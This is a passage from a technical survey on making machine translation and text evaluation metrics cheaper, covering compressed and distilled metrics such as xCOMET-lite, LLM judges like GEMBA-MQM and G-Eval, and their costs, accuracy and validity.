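Larionov and colleagues tested five kinds of adapter. The best, which sits in parallel with the network's own layers, cut memory use by 32% for COMET and doubled the speed of the backward pass, the step that calculates how to change the weights. Training took 3 hours 30 minutes, compared with 5 hours 4 minutes without adapters. Tau was 0.289, compared with 0.275 for ordinary training on the same data and 0.290 for the official COMET model, which was trained on about four times as much data. For COMETINHO, tau rose from 0.243 to 0.252. Larionov and colleagues could not explain why adapters improved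 the scores. They used the original settings throughout, so ordinary training might have scored as well with better tuning.

The extra layers also slow down scoring. Scoring needs only the forward pass, in which COMET processed 5,128 tokens per second with these adapters and 6,247 without. At these speeds, about seven hours of scoring on the same machines would use up the 94 minutes saved in training. Adapters therefore suit people who train many versions of a metric, or whose GPUs have too little memory for ordinary training, but they are a poor choice for a metric that thousands of people will run.

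### Fewer texts and fewer layers

Pedro Ramos, who had worked on COMETINHO, developed a successor in a master's thesis, *Energy Efficiency in Natural Language Processing* (Ramos, 2023). The new metric is distilled and needs no reference. It has 2.3 times as many parameters as COMETINHO but runs 2.1 times faster. Its tau is 9% higher, and only 3% below that of the best metric of its kind when the work began. Leaving out the reference probably accounts for much of the speed, since the network has less text to process. It also removes the cost of writing references, which can easily exceed the cost of the compute.

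Another approach keeps the whole network but stops early on easy examples. DeeBERT works this way, but it saved almost nothing in the EffEval tests. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, had more success with a reference-free version of COMET. They trained it to produce a score after each of its 24 layers, along with an estimate of that score's difference from the final layer's score. The program stops as soon as the estimated error falls below a threshold.

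With half the compute, the early-exit metric's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.309 to 0.292. Stopping every example at layer 13, which uses slightly more than half the compute, gave 0.278, so using error estimates to decide when to stop does help. Ordinary COMET, trained on the same data without early exits, reached 0.327. That is 0.035 higher than the half-compute result, a gap about twice the 0.017 drop that Zouhar and colleagues emphasised.

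The method suits reranking better than evaluation, which needs an accurate score for every output. In reranking, the program runs one layer on every candidate translation, then runs more layers only on those that still have a good chance of winning. Zouhar and colleagues again halved the compute with little loss of quality.

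## 2024: compressing an 11-billion-parameter translation metric

While some groups were shrinking BERTScore and COMET, the best translation metrics kept growing. COMET had 582 million parameters. By 2023 two of the strongest metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, had 10.7 to 13 billion, and a third, GEMBA-MQM, relied on prompts to GPT-4. In 2024 Larionov and colleagues applied three standard compression methods to xCOMET. Each method saved a lot of memory or a lot of time, but an existing smaller xCOMET did better than several of the compressed versions.

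### A score and a set of marked errors

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues introduced the metric in *xCOMET* (2023). Like COMET, it scores each translation, but it also labels every token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. For example, if a system translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!", COMET returns one low score, while xCOMET should also mark "I" and "Spanish" as errors.

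xCOMET comes in two sizes, XL with 3.5 billion parameters and XXL with 10.7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of XXL take up 21.4 GB before the GPU has loaded any text. Larionov and colleagues measured a peak of 22.3 GB with eight translations at a time. That just fits on the RTX 3090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB, but not on the cheaper cards that many students and small labs own.

### The energy of scoring 10 million pairs

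They estimate that filtering 10 million sentence pairs of web text with XXL would take 142.2 hours, use 42.6 kWh, and emit 15.6 kg of CO2e. The energy and emissions figures both correspond to a power draw of 300 watts. At the 350 watts they stated, the job would use about 50 kWh and emit 18.3 kg.

The running time is also uncertain. In the paper's speed tests on the RTX 3090, XXL scored 24.2 pairs per second without references and 10 per second with them. Web text has no separate reference, so the job would take 115 hours and use about 40 kWh, which happens to be close to the published figure. With references, it would take 278 hours and use 97 kWh.

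The 2019 estimate of 27 kWh for training the base Transformer once includes data center overhead, which the xCOMET figures leave out. Without overhead, the estimate is 17 kWh, so filtering the data would take two to three times as much electricity as training a small translation system on it. The true ratio is probably higher, because the 350 watts cover only the GPU, while the 2019 estimate also counted the processors and memory. At $0.10 per kWh, the electricity for filtering would cost only about $4 to $5. For a group with one GPU, the five-day wait is the bigger problem.

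### Fewer bits and fewer layers

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible values, spaced evenly between the smallest weight α and the largest weight β:

step = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

If the weights run from −0.6 to 0.6, 3 bits give eight values 0.171 apart. A weight of 0.25 becomes number 5 on this scale, counting from 0, which converts back to 0.257. A method called GPTQ reduces the damage from this rounding. It runs sample text through the network and, one layer at a time, chooses the rounded weights that change the layer's output least.

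Larionov and colleagues used GPTQ to make versions of the metric with 8-, 4-, 3- and 2-bit weights, and recommended the 8-bit or 3-bit version. They also tried QLoRA, which stores weights in 4 bits and converts each layer back to higher precision just before using it.

The researchers pruned XXL by removing between 4 and 20 of its 48 layers, starting just below the top layer. They kept the top layer because the parts that produce the score and the error labels depend on it. They then fine-tuned a small selection of the remaining parameters for one epoch on human-rated translations. In a separate test, they set the four smallest weights in every block of eight to zero.

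The table gives results for over 16,000 news translations from WMT's 2022 data, scored with references. Kendall's tau is an average over three language pairs (Chinese to English, English to German and English to Russian). Memory is measured with batches of eight, and speed with the largest batch that fits on an RTX 3090.

| Version | Kendall's tau | Peak memory | Translations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
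| XXL, uncompressed | 0.433 | 22.3 GB | 10.0 |
| XXL, 8-bit GPTQ | 0.433 | 13.8 GB | 3.0 |
| XXL, 3-bit GPTQ | 0.435 | 8.0 GB | 3.2 |
| XXL, 4-bit QLoRA | 0.429 | 9.1 GB | 9.4 |
| XXL, 8 layers removed | 0.417 | 19.4 GB | 12.2 |
| XXL, 16 layers removed | 0.398 | 15.9 GB | 15.3 |
| XXL, half the weights set to zero | 0.418 | 22.8 GB | ran out of memory |
| XL, uncompressed | 0.421 | 7.8 GB | 30.5 |

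GPTQ cut memory by almost two thirds with no loss of quality, but it made the metric three times slower. Larionov and colleagues thought the cause was unoptimized GPU code for these formats. 3-bit GPTQ lets more people run the metric but raises the energy per score, threefold if the GPU draws the same power. QLoRA is the better compromise for most users, since it runs at almost full speed on a 12 GB card.

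Removing 8 layers made the metric 22% faster and lowered tau by 0.016. Setting half the weights to zero saved no memory, because the software still stored the zeros, but it made XXL 31% faster and lowered tau by 0.015. XXL's speed rose from 22.5 to 29.4 translations per second on the A100, a data center GPU with enough memory for the test.

Uncompressed XL, in the last row, has a higher tau than either version of XXL with layers removed, uses less than half the memory and runs at least twice as fast. Only the quantized versions of XXL have a higher tau than XL. QLoRA scores 0.008 higher but takes three times as long to run, and 3-bit GPTQ scores 0.014 higher but takes nearly ten times as long. A researcher who finds XXL too large should usually try XL first.

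### xCOMET-lite

Distillation gave a much larger saving. Larionov and colleagues built their small metric, xCOMET-lite, as follows:

1. Sample 500,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs (English with Russian, German and Chinese) from a collection of web text, and keep those with the highest xCOMET-XXL scores.
2. Translate the source sentences with a range of older and newer systems. Make further bad translations by dropping or replacing 15% of the words in the references, or by translating them into French or Japanese and back.
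3. Run XXL on all of these to get a score and an error label for every token. After removing duplicates and adding the reverse translation directions, they had 14 million examples.
4. Train mDeBERTa, a multilingual network with 278 million parameters, to reproduce both the scores and the labels.

| Metric | Parameters | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 10.7 billion | 0.433 |
| xCOMET-XL | 3.5 billion | 0.421 |
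| xCOMET-lite | 278 million | 0.388 |
| BLEURT-20 | 579 million | 0.365 |
| COMET-22 | 581 million | 0.361 |
| COMETINHO | 117 million | 0.311 |
| mDeBERTa trained only on human ratings | 278 million | 0.298 |

xCOMET-lite has 2.6% of XXL's parameters, needs 1.6 GB of memory and scores 146 translations per second, about 15 times as many as XXL. It also did better than BLEURT-20 and COMET-22, later versions of BLEURT and COMET with twice as many parameters. The last row shows how much the 14 million examples contributed, since the same network trained on a much smaller set of human ratings did worse than COMETINHO.

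According to the abstract, xCOMET-lite keeps 92.1% of XXL's quality, but its score of 0.388 is only 89.6% of XXL's 0.433. That score is about 92% of XL's, so Larionov and colleagues may have divided by XL's score by mistake. On a second dataset without references, xCOMET-lite scored 0.363 against 0.385 for XXL, or 94%. They reported that xCOMET-lite beat XL on English to Russian, by 0.422 to 0.414. Another table in the same paper gives XL 0.448 for Russian and 0.415 for German, so the win may come from swapped column labels.

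Building xCOMET-lite used more compute than the job that motivated it, filtering 10 million pairs. Labeling all 14 million examples took 389 hours on an RTX 3090 if XXL scored 10 per second, while the filtering takes 115 hours. The small metric would save time overall only after filtering about 36 million pairs, even without counting the time spent on training and generating the translations. As with FrugalScore, the users of the released metric can reach that total together.

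They also combined the methods. Quantizing xCOMET-lite to 4 bits lowered tau from 0.388 to 0.379, and 8 bits lowered it to 0.369. Pruning lowered it much more, to 0.240 with two of its 12 layers removed, 0.264 with four and 0.201 with six, all below COMETINHO. The small network probably has few redundant layers. Quantization preserves most of the quality but has little practical value here, because it saves less than half a gigabyte on a model that already fits on almost any GPU.

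### What the lost correlation costs

A drop in tau from 0.433 to 0.388 means that the metric ranks about 69% of pairs as the judges did instead of 72%. The effect on a comparison of two translation systems depends on how many segments the researcher averages over. If ratings and scores follow a normal distribution and the metric's errors are random, the chance of picking the better system is roughly

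P = Φ(r × d × √n)

Here n is the number of segments and d is the true quality gap between the systems, measured in standard deviations of the difference on a single segment. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r = sin(πτ/2) is the Pearson correlation that corresponds to τ. The value of r is 0.63 for XXL and 0.57 for xCOMET-lite.

| Quality gap d | Segments | XXL picks the better system | xCOMET-lite picks the better system |
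|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 74% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 65% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 90% | 87% |

The small metric trails the larger one by at most three points in these examples. When two systems are close and the test set is small, both metrics are unreliable, and the larger one is little better.

xCOMET-lite needs about 21% more segments to reach the same certainty as XXL, and the system under test has to translate them. On an RTX 3090, XXL takes 0.1 seconds per translation and xCOMET-lite 0.007. Once generating a translation takes more than about 0.44 seconds on the same GPU, the extra translations use more compute than the small metric saves. For a slow system, the large metric is therefore the cheaper way to reach a given level of certainty.

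Averaging does not remove errors that always favor the same system. Some teams in WMT's 2025 competition optimized their translations to score well on metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left such systems out, agreement with human rankings of the systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.711 to 0.756 for the 12-billion-parameter MetricX-25, but hardly changed for chrF (0.789 to 0.786). A distilled metric will tend to copy such biases from the large one, so checking xCOMET-lite's result with XXL may give the same wrong answer.

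In filtering, each score determines whether one sentence pair is kept, so there is no averaging. If a researcher kept the top-scoring half of 10 million pairs, then under the same normal assumption, and with the tau values measured without references, XXL would keep 69.2% of the 5 million pairs that people would rate in the better half, and xCOMET-lite 68.2%. The small metric would lose about 55,000 more good pairs but finish in 8 hours instead of 115. The time saved is worth that loss for English paired with German, Russian or Chinese. Larionov and colleagues ran no tests on languages with little training text, where COMETINHO had lost almost four times as much correlation as on other languages. They also warned that fast metrics might encourage people to filter much larger collections, which could cancel the energy savings.

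### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced the 13-billion-parameter network behind earlier versions of Google's MetricX with Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. On WMT's 2024 data, the new metric ranked 55.5% of pairs of English-to-German translations as the judges had, against 53.2% for its predecessor. For Japanese to Chinese, it rose from 53.9% to 57.7%. Results for ranking whole systems were mixed, with the score for English to German falling from 87.4 to 85.8. The team had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the small differences may be chance. They also built GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter model that marks errors about as well as xCOMET.

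WMT's 2025 test was much harder on dedicated metrics. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric | Parameters | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | none | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | 581 million | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | 12 billion | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| CometKiwi | about 560 million | 0.484 | 0.526 |

MetricX-25 had 20 times as many parameters as COMET-22 and did no better, and chrF, which counts characters, beat both. Lavie and colleagues also included a control metric that scores the translation without using the source or a reference. It scored 0.494 on segments, higher than CometKiwi, a version of COMET that compares the translation with its source. A metric can therefore get a respectable score on this test without measuring whether the translation means the same as the original.

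Smaller metrics have done well on other data. *PEAR* (2026) describes a metric that compares two translations of the same sentence and predicts how much better one is. On WMT's 2024 data, a version with 560 million parameters averaged 70.1. MetricX-24 scored 69.9 with 3.7 billion parameters, and xCOMET scored 69.5 with a listed size of 24 billion, which probably counts several models combined. CometKiwi, the same size as the small PEAR, scored 64.0, so how a metric is trained and makes comparisons matters more than size here. Comparing every pair would use up much of the compute saved, since 20 systems make 190 pairs per sentence. PEAR can avoid this by comparing every translation with the same fixed one.

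Seeing other translations of the same text can also help a metric that scores one translation at a time. *COMET-poly* (2025) adds them to the input and reports that the result can match GEMBA, a metric that prompts a large language model, while running much faster. At WMT 2025, however, the version with two extra translations scored lower than an updated GEMBA, with 0.506 against 0.533 on segments and 0.626 against 0.811 on systems.

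CometKiwi did better on a benchmark described in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), in which a model must pick the translation that people rated higher. On the harder examples, the three-year-old metric did about as well as much larger language models on German and better than all of them on Chinese. Together with its weak showing at WMT 2025, this suggests that the ranking of metrics depends heavily on the languages and the length of the texts, so researchers should test a metric on data like their own before choosing it.

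The 2026 edition of the task covered 21 language pairs. WMT (2026) accepted that scoring all of them might not be computationally feasible for every team, and named eight to score first. The planned baselines, listed in July, included four general-purpose language models but not xCOMET or MetricX, and COMET-22 was the only metric among them trained on human ratings. The organizers presented their findings in October with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

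Other work from 2026 also favors models of moderate size. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark the errors and correct them in a single pass. At the system level, these models agreed with human judgments better than traditional neural metrics. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompted a commercial language model and discarded any prompt that did no better than xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi. Scoring the whole 2026 test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. To reduce output, they asked for a score without a list of errors or a justification, and to reduce input, they scored up to 20 segments per request.

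## 2023 to 2026: language models as judges

Researchers trained the networks COMET, xCOMET and MetricX to score translations. In 2023 some began to skip that training. They described the scoring task in words to a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 and used its answer as the score. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. It needs no rated examples and often no reference, and changing the prompt is enough to adapt it to a new task. However, each score takes much more compute, because a very large network has to read a long prompt and write an answer for every output.

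### From a prompt to a score

A judge's prompt usually describes the task and the criteria, includes the text to be scored and specifies the answer format. In pointwise judging, the model rates one output at a time, for example from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it gets two outputs and picks the better one.

Two Microsoft researchers tried a very simple pointwise prompt for translation in February 2023. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) describes how they asked GPT models for a single score per translation, without showing them any examples. The scores agreed with human ratings better than those of any other metric on WMT's 2022 data. Later that year, Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, replaced the single score with a list of errors:

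1. The prompt tells GPT-4 that it is an annotator of translation quality.
2. It gives three worked examples with their errors marked. The examples are the same for every language pair, so nobody has to write new ones for a new language.
3. It gives the source text and the translation, and asks for every error with its type (such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style) and its severity.
4. A program adds up 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one.

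GEMBA-MQM gives 7 penalty points to a translation with one major and two minor errors. In WMT's 2023 test, whose data no participant had seen, it ranked 96.5% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators. The figure was 95.2% for an ensemble of xCOMET models, 93.5% for COMET and 85.9% for BLEU. On a combined measure that also covers single segments, GEMBA-MQM scored 0.802, lower than xCOMET's 0.825.

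Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of metric. One prompt included an error type called "locale convention", for problems with things like currency and date formats. GPT-3.5 marked this error in a correct translation from Czech because the text mentioned euros, and the category made up 32% of all the errors it marked. When Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.0% on their Czech and German data but fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on WMT's 2022 data.

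*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) evaluates summaries and chatbot replies with a prompt that defines one criterion, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The language model first writes a list of evaluation steps, which becomes part of the prompt. To evaluate a summary, it then reads the article and the summary and gives a score.

These numbers are nearly always whole, and one of them, often 3, tends to dominate, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model gives it:

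score = Σ p(s) × s

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 answers per rating. If 12 answers are 4, six are 3 and two are 5, the score is (48 + 18 + 10) / 20 = 3.8.

On SummEval, a set of summaries that people had rated on four criteria, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. Spearman's correlation compares the rank order of scores and ratings. UniEval, a much smaller network trained for evaluation, reached 0.474, and BERTScore only 0.225. G-Eval's weighting added little, since it reached 0.502 without it.

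### The bill for 1,000 summaries

Providers charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. The cost of judging is therefore

items × criteria × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a researcher wants to score 1,000 summaries on four criteria, with a separate call for each criterion. Each call gives the judge 1,500 tokens of instructions, article and summary, and the judge writes a 200-token reply with a justification and a score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists this model, one of the strongest on sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Each call therefore costs 1.2 cents for input and 0.8 cents for output, so the 4,000 calls cost $80.

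The table gives the same calculation for three OpenAI models. OpenAI lists the prices of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, and Yotta Labs (2026) gives those of the small GPT-6 Luna. The last column includes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, which providers bill as output.

| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One call per criterion | 20 calls per criterion | One call with reasoning |
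|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $100 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $80 | $1,600 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $20 | $400 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1 | $20 | $5 |

A local neural metric that takes half a GPU-second per summary would need 500 GPU-seconds to score 1,000 summaries. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs 28 cents, about 1/290 of the cost of judging them with Claude Fable 5.2 but more than a quarter of the cost with Luna. The choice of judge therefore affects the cost much more than the choice between a small judge and a local metric.

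Published costs for scoring translations are similar. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) cite their earlier estimate that scoring 60,000 translations with GEMBA-MQM would cost almost $1,000, or about $16 per thousand.

Judging can also cost more than generation. If Claude Fable 5.2 had written the summaries too, it would have needed about one call to write each summary, compared with four to score it. Asking for all four scores in one call would cut the judging cost to about a quarter, but the scores might then influence one another. Researchers who can wait for the results can also use batch processing, which halves the price of GPT-6 Astra, according to CloudZero.

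The energy is harder to estimate because providers do not publish figures for judging. If each of the 4,000 calls used 0.24 watt-hours, Google's figure for its median text prompt, the total would be about 1 kWh. The local metric would use about 0.05 kWh on a 350-watt GPU, excluding data center overhead.

### What the extra money buys

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the best recent comparison, which covers five tasks. For each task, it picks the best of 48 existing metrics on validation data and compares it with LLM judges given the instructions originally written for human raters. The table gives Kendall's tau with human feedback, which for code was whether programmers accepted the suggestion.

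| Task | Rated outputs | Best existing metric | GPT-4o-mini judge | Qwen3-32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 360 | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.294 |
| Chatbot answers | 20,324 | 0.327 | 0.259 | 0.334 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.272 |
| Code suggestions | 5,204 | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| Travel plans | 72 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.276 |

The judge that used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, did better than the best existing metric on four tasks. Its lead was tiny on chatbot answers, for which some of the 48 metrics were designed. Its lead was largest on travel plans, for which nobody had designed a metric, but that dataset is so small that the judge's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.47. On code suggestions, both judges did worse than an existing metric, and Qwen's scores were almost unrelated to what programmers accepted.

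In translation, which has good dedicated metrics, the advantage of a language model judge depends on what it is used for. At WMT 2025, GPT-4.1 beat BLEU only in ranking whole systems, so a researcher might pay for a judge to choose between two systems but would have less reason to pay for one to filter individual sentences.

A stronger judge does not always help. In the G-Eval tests, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the average correlation from 0.401 to 0.514 on summaries, but only from 0.585 to 0.588 on chatbot replies. It therefore makes sense to test a small judge against a sample of human ratings before paying 80 times as much for a frontier one. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from late 2026, which might do better.

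Ryan and colleagues got closer agreement with human ratings by combining metrics. Their program, also called AutoMetrics, has a language model write 17 judge prompts for a task and adds suitable existing metrics. It then uses regression on fewer than 100 human ratings to select and weight the most useful of these. With Qwen3-32B, it had the highest tau on all five tasks, including 0.382 on product descriptions and 0.145 on code. Selection requires running many judges, and several may remain in the final metric, so each score can take more compute than one from a single judge.

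### Are judges valid and reliable?

By August 2025 researchers had published thousands of papers about LLM judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argued that the field had adopted these judges too early. It borrowed two terms from the social sciences, where a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

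Their first objection is that researchers test judges against human ratings that were collected under different instructions. SummEval's annotators rated the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. One later paper asked its judge to rate fluency from 1 to 3 with a different definition, another used the word "disfluency", which refers to a speech disorder, and a third gave no definition. All three had their judges score summaries singly or in pairs. A high correlation with SummEval's ratings therefore does not establish that a judge measures fluency as SummEval defined it.

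This objection applies to other metrics too. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval is measured against the same ratings, and BERTScore has no definition of fluency. Poor human ratings weaken the evidence for both judges and dedicated metrics, so they are a reason to collect better ratings rather than to prefer either kind of metric.

Chehbouni and colleagues also collected evidence of specific faults. Language models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their scores can depend on the length of an answer or its position in the prompt. In one study, small changes to harmful texts led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. Averaging many calls does not remove errors like these.

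Such faults do the most damage when someone is trying to raise the score, as on a public leaderboard or when a judge provides the reward in training. They matter less when a researcher compares two of their own models that nobody has tuned for the judge. Even then, a model could win the comparison by writing longer answers.

Judges may also prefer text from models like themselves. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even where human raters had preferred the writers' summaries. The evidence is weak because the human raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Using a judge from a different company than the models under test is an easy precaution.

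Chehbouni and colleagues also worried that judges may have seen popular benchmarks during training, which would inflate their results. WMT's blind tests largely avoid this problem for translation because the organisers release new data each year, but most other tasks have no such test.

Ryan and colleagues tested their combined metrics for sensitivity and stability as well as correlation. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened outputs that score lower than the original. Stability is high when rewording an output without changing its quality leaves its score unchanged. The combined metrics did well on both, but a language model generated the ways of making outputs worse, so the test may miss faults that language models do not detect.

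Chehbouni and colleagues accepted that language model judges are generally cheaper than human raters, but objected that researchers count only this saving and ignore the environmental impact and the lost income of crowdworkers. They also noted that few groups had looked for judges that use less compute. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give typical prices of $5 for a human judgment and a cent or less for a language model's.

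### Several translations in one prompt

Most of a GEMBA-MQM prompt is instructions and worked examples that are the same in every call. Larionov and Eger put several translations into one prompt so that the model would process this part only once for the whole group. They tested five language models on WMT's 2023 data with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 translations per prompt.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to shorten the source texts and translations before they reach the judge, while keeping the words that matter for finding errors. Training took 128 GPU-hours. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, which they tested only on English to German because of the expense.

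| Translations per prompt | Tokens | Pearson's r | Tokens, shortened texts | Pearson's r, shortened texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 million | 0.613 | 4.7 million | 0.603 |
| 2 | 4.1 million | 0.340 | 3.8 million | 0.498 |
| 4 | 2.8 million | 0.384 | 2.6 million | 0.548 |
| 8 | 2.1 million | 0.269 | 1.9 million | 0.189 |
| 16 | 1.7 million | 0.015 | 1.7 million | 0.028 |

Putting four translations in each prompt halved token use but lowered the correlation by 37%, or by 11% with shortened texts. With 16 per prompt, the scores were useless. GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell less, from 0.455 for single translations to 0.304 for batches of 16, while its token use fell from 13.6 million to 2.9 million. The three open models lost more than half their correlation at almost every batch size. The correlations do not fall smoothly as batches grow, so chance probably affects some of them.

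Newer models may handle long batches better. Garland and Berger scored up to 20 segments per request in 2026. But researchers can now get most of the same saving without batching, because providers discount cached input, which is the start of a prompt that they have recently processed. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for it and Anthropic a fortieth.

Larionov and Eger's token counts for GPT-4o-mini allow an estimate of the effect of prompt caching. For batches of 2 to 16 translations, the totals fit 16 million tokens of shared prompt divided by the batch size, plus 1.9 million for the translations and answers. With single translations, the shared prompt would then account for 11.7 million of the 13.6 million tokens. If it were long enough for the provider to cache, at a tenth of the price, it would cost as much as 1.2 million ordinary tokens, bringing the total to the equivalent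 of 3.1 million. That is close to the 2.9 million for batches of 16, and the model would still judge each translation separately.

### More calls for the uncertain scores

Language model judges give different scores when asked the same question repeatedly, and scores vary more for some questions than for others. Researchers who repeat calls usually make the same number for every output, but Saha and colleagues make more calls for the outputs whose scores vary most.

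Suppose one output's scores have a variance of 0.9, another's have a variance of 0.1, and the budget is 100 calls. The standard error of an average is √(variance / calls). With 50 calls each, the standard errors are 0.13 and 0.04. With 90 calls for the first output and 10 for the second, both are 0.10. Splitting the calls equally would take 180 calls to reduce the larger error to 0.10.

If the variances are known, the best rule is to make each new call on the output whose variance divided by its number of calls so far is highest. In practice the variances aren't known beforehand, so Saha and colleagues' method, ROBIN-HOOD, starts with an equal number of calls for each output and estimates the variances from them. It then follows the same rule with a deliberately high estimate of each variance, which keeps an output from getting too few calls because its first few scores happened to agree.

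ROBIN-HOOD, a method for allocating judge calls, was tested on 1,000 chatbot answers with two small judges and four criteria. Each call was simulated by drawing at random from 30 ratings collected beforehand for each answer and criterion. The measure was the largest error in any answer's average score. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, this error was 0.265 after 50,000 calls with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.291 after 100,000 calls with equal allocation.

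Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD halves the number of calls, but their table supports this in only four of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, the other results can also be converted into numbers of calls. By this conversion, equal allocation would need 1.4 to 2.4 times as many calls to match ROBIN-HOOD at 50,000.

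The saving applies only to researchers who make a great many calls. ROBIN-HOOD divided its first 20,164 calls equally among the answers, about 20 each, so a researcher who plans three calls per answer would gain nothing. At a cent per call, 50 calls for each of 1,000 answers cost $500 per criterion. Comparing two systems requires only an accurate average over the whole test set, so the method suits uses in which each individual score matters, such as choosing training examples.

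### OmniScore

FrugalScore and xCOMET-lite are small networks that learned to copy larger neural metrics. The same can be done with a judge. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe OmniScore, a family of such networks from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. They built it as follows:

1. Collect 563,539 texts in 107 languages from translation, summarization, question answering, headline writing, paraphrasing and chat.
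2. Have GPT-4.1 rate each one from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness to the source.
3. Train a small network to predict the four ratings. It reads the text once and has a separate output for each criterion, so one pass gives all four scores.

The networks have between 17 million and about 600 million parameters. Alam and colleagues tested them on 8,617 texts in six languages, and two people rated each text. The table shows the average distance from the human scores, the share of predictions within one point of those scores, and the time and cost per 1,000 texts.

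| Model | Parameters | Average error | Within one point | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniScore, mxbai-large | 335 million | 0.78 | 74% | 3.24 | $0.03 |
| OmniScore, Ettin-32M | 32 million | 0.80 | 73% | 0.33 | $0.01 |
| OmniScore, Ettin-17M | 17 million | 0.84 | 70% | 0.13 | $0.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as judge | not published | 1.01 | 70% | 312 | $0.35 |

The largest of these networks was almost 100 times as fast as the Gemini judge and cost about a twelfth as much. The true saving is probably larger, because the network's 3.24 seconds of computation would cost 3 cents only on a GPU that rents for $33 an hour.

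The accuracy figures are much less impressive. The average human score was 4.33, so a program that gave every text a 5 would have an average error of 5 − 4.33 = 0.67, lower than that of any model in the comparison. It would also beat every model on headlines, question answering, summaries and translations, and lose only on paraphrases, where human scores were lower. The results show that OmniScore's scores are closer to human scores than Gemini's, but not that it can tell a good text from a bad one. Correlation with human scores would test whether it can. Alam and colleagues list Pearson's r among their measures, but their main results give only errors and the share of scores within one point of the human score.

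Their check on the training labels has the same weakness. They report an agreement of 0.90 between GPT-4.1 and human raters, using an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the largest possible variance. When most ratings are 4 or 5, the index is high even if the raters disagree about which texts deserve a 5.

OmniScore did worst on summaries, with an average error of 1.09 against 0.91 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The training labels may be the reason. GPT-4.1 gave the summaries in the training data an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave those in the test data an average of 4.24. The texts were different, but both sets came from the same collection of BBC news summaries, so much of the gap is probably because GPT-4.1 applied the criterion more strictly.

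Alam and colleagues write that their small networks probably inherit GPT-4.1's preferences and systematic errors, may do worse in languages with little training text, and are less suited than large models to long, complex documents. They also advise against relying on OmniScore alone in medical or legal settings.

The 563,539 labels also cost money, about $2,800 if each one cost half a cent, as a call to GPT-6 Sol does in the summary example. Users of the public models would together have to score almost 9 million texts to save that much compared with using the Gemini judge.

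### When the judge changes

Scores from a commercial judge are hard to reproduce, a drawback that the price per token doesn't reflect. In the paper that introduced GEMBA-MQM, Kocmi and Federmann warned that OpenAI could update or withdraw GPT-4 at any time, so a result holds only for the time of the test. They cited a study that found GPT-4's performance had fluctuated during 2023, and they advised researchers to be careful about using GEMBA-MQM to claim an improvement over other methods.

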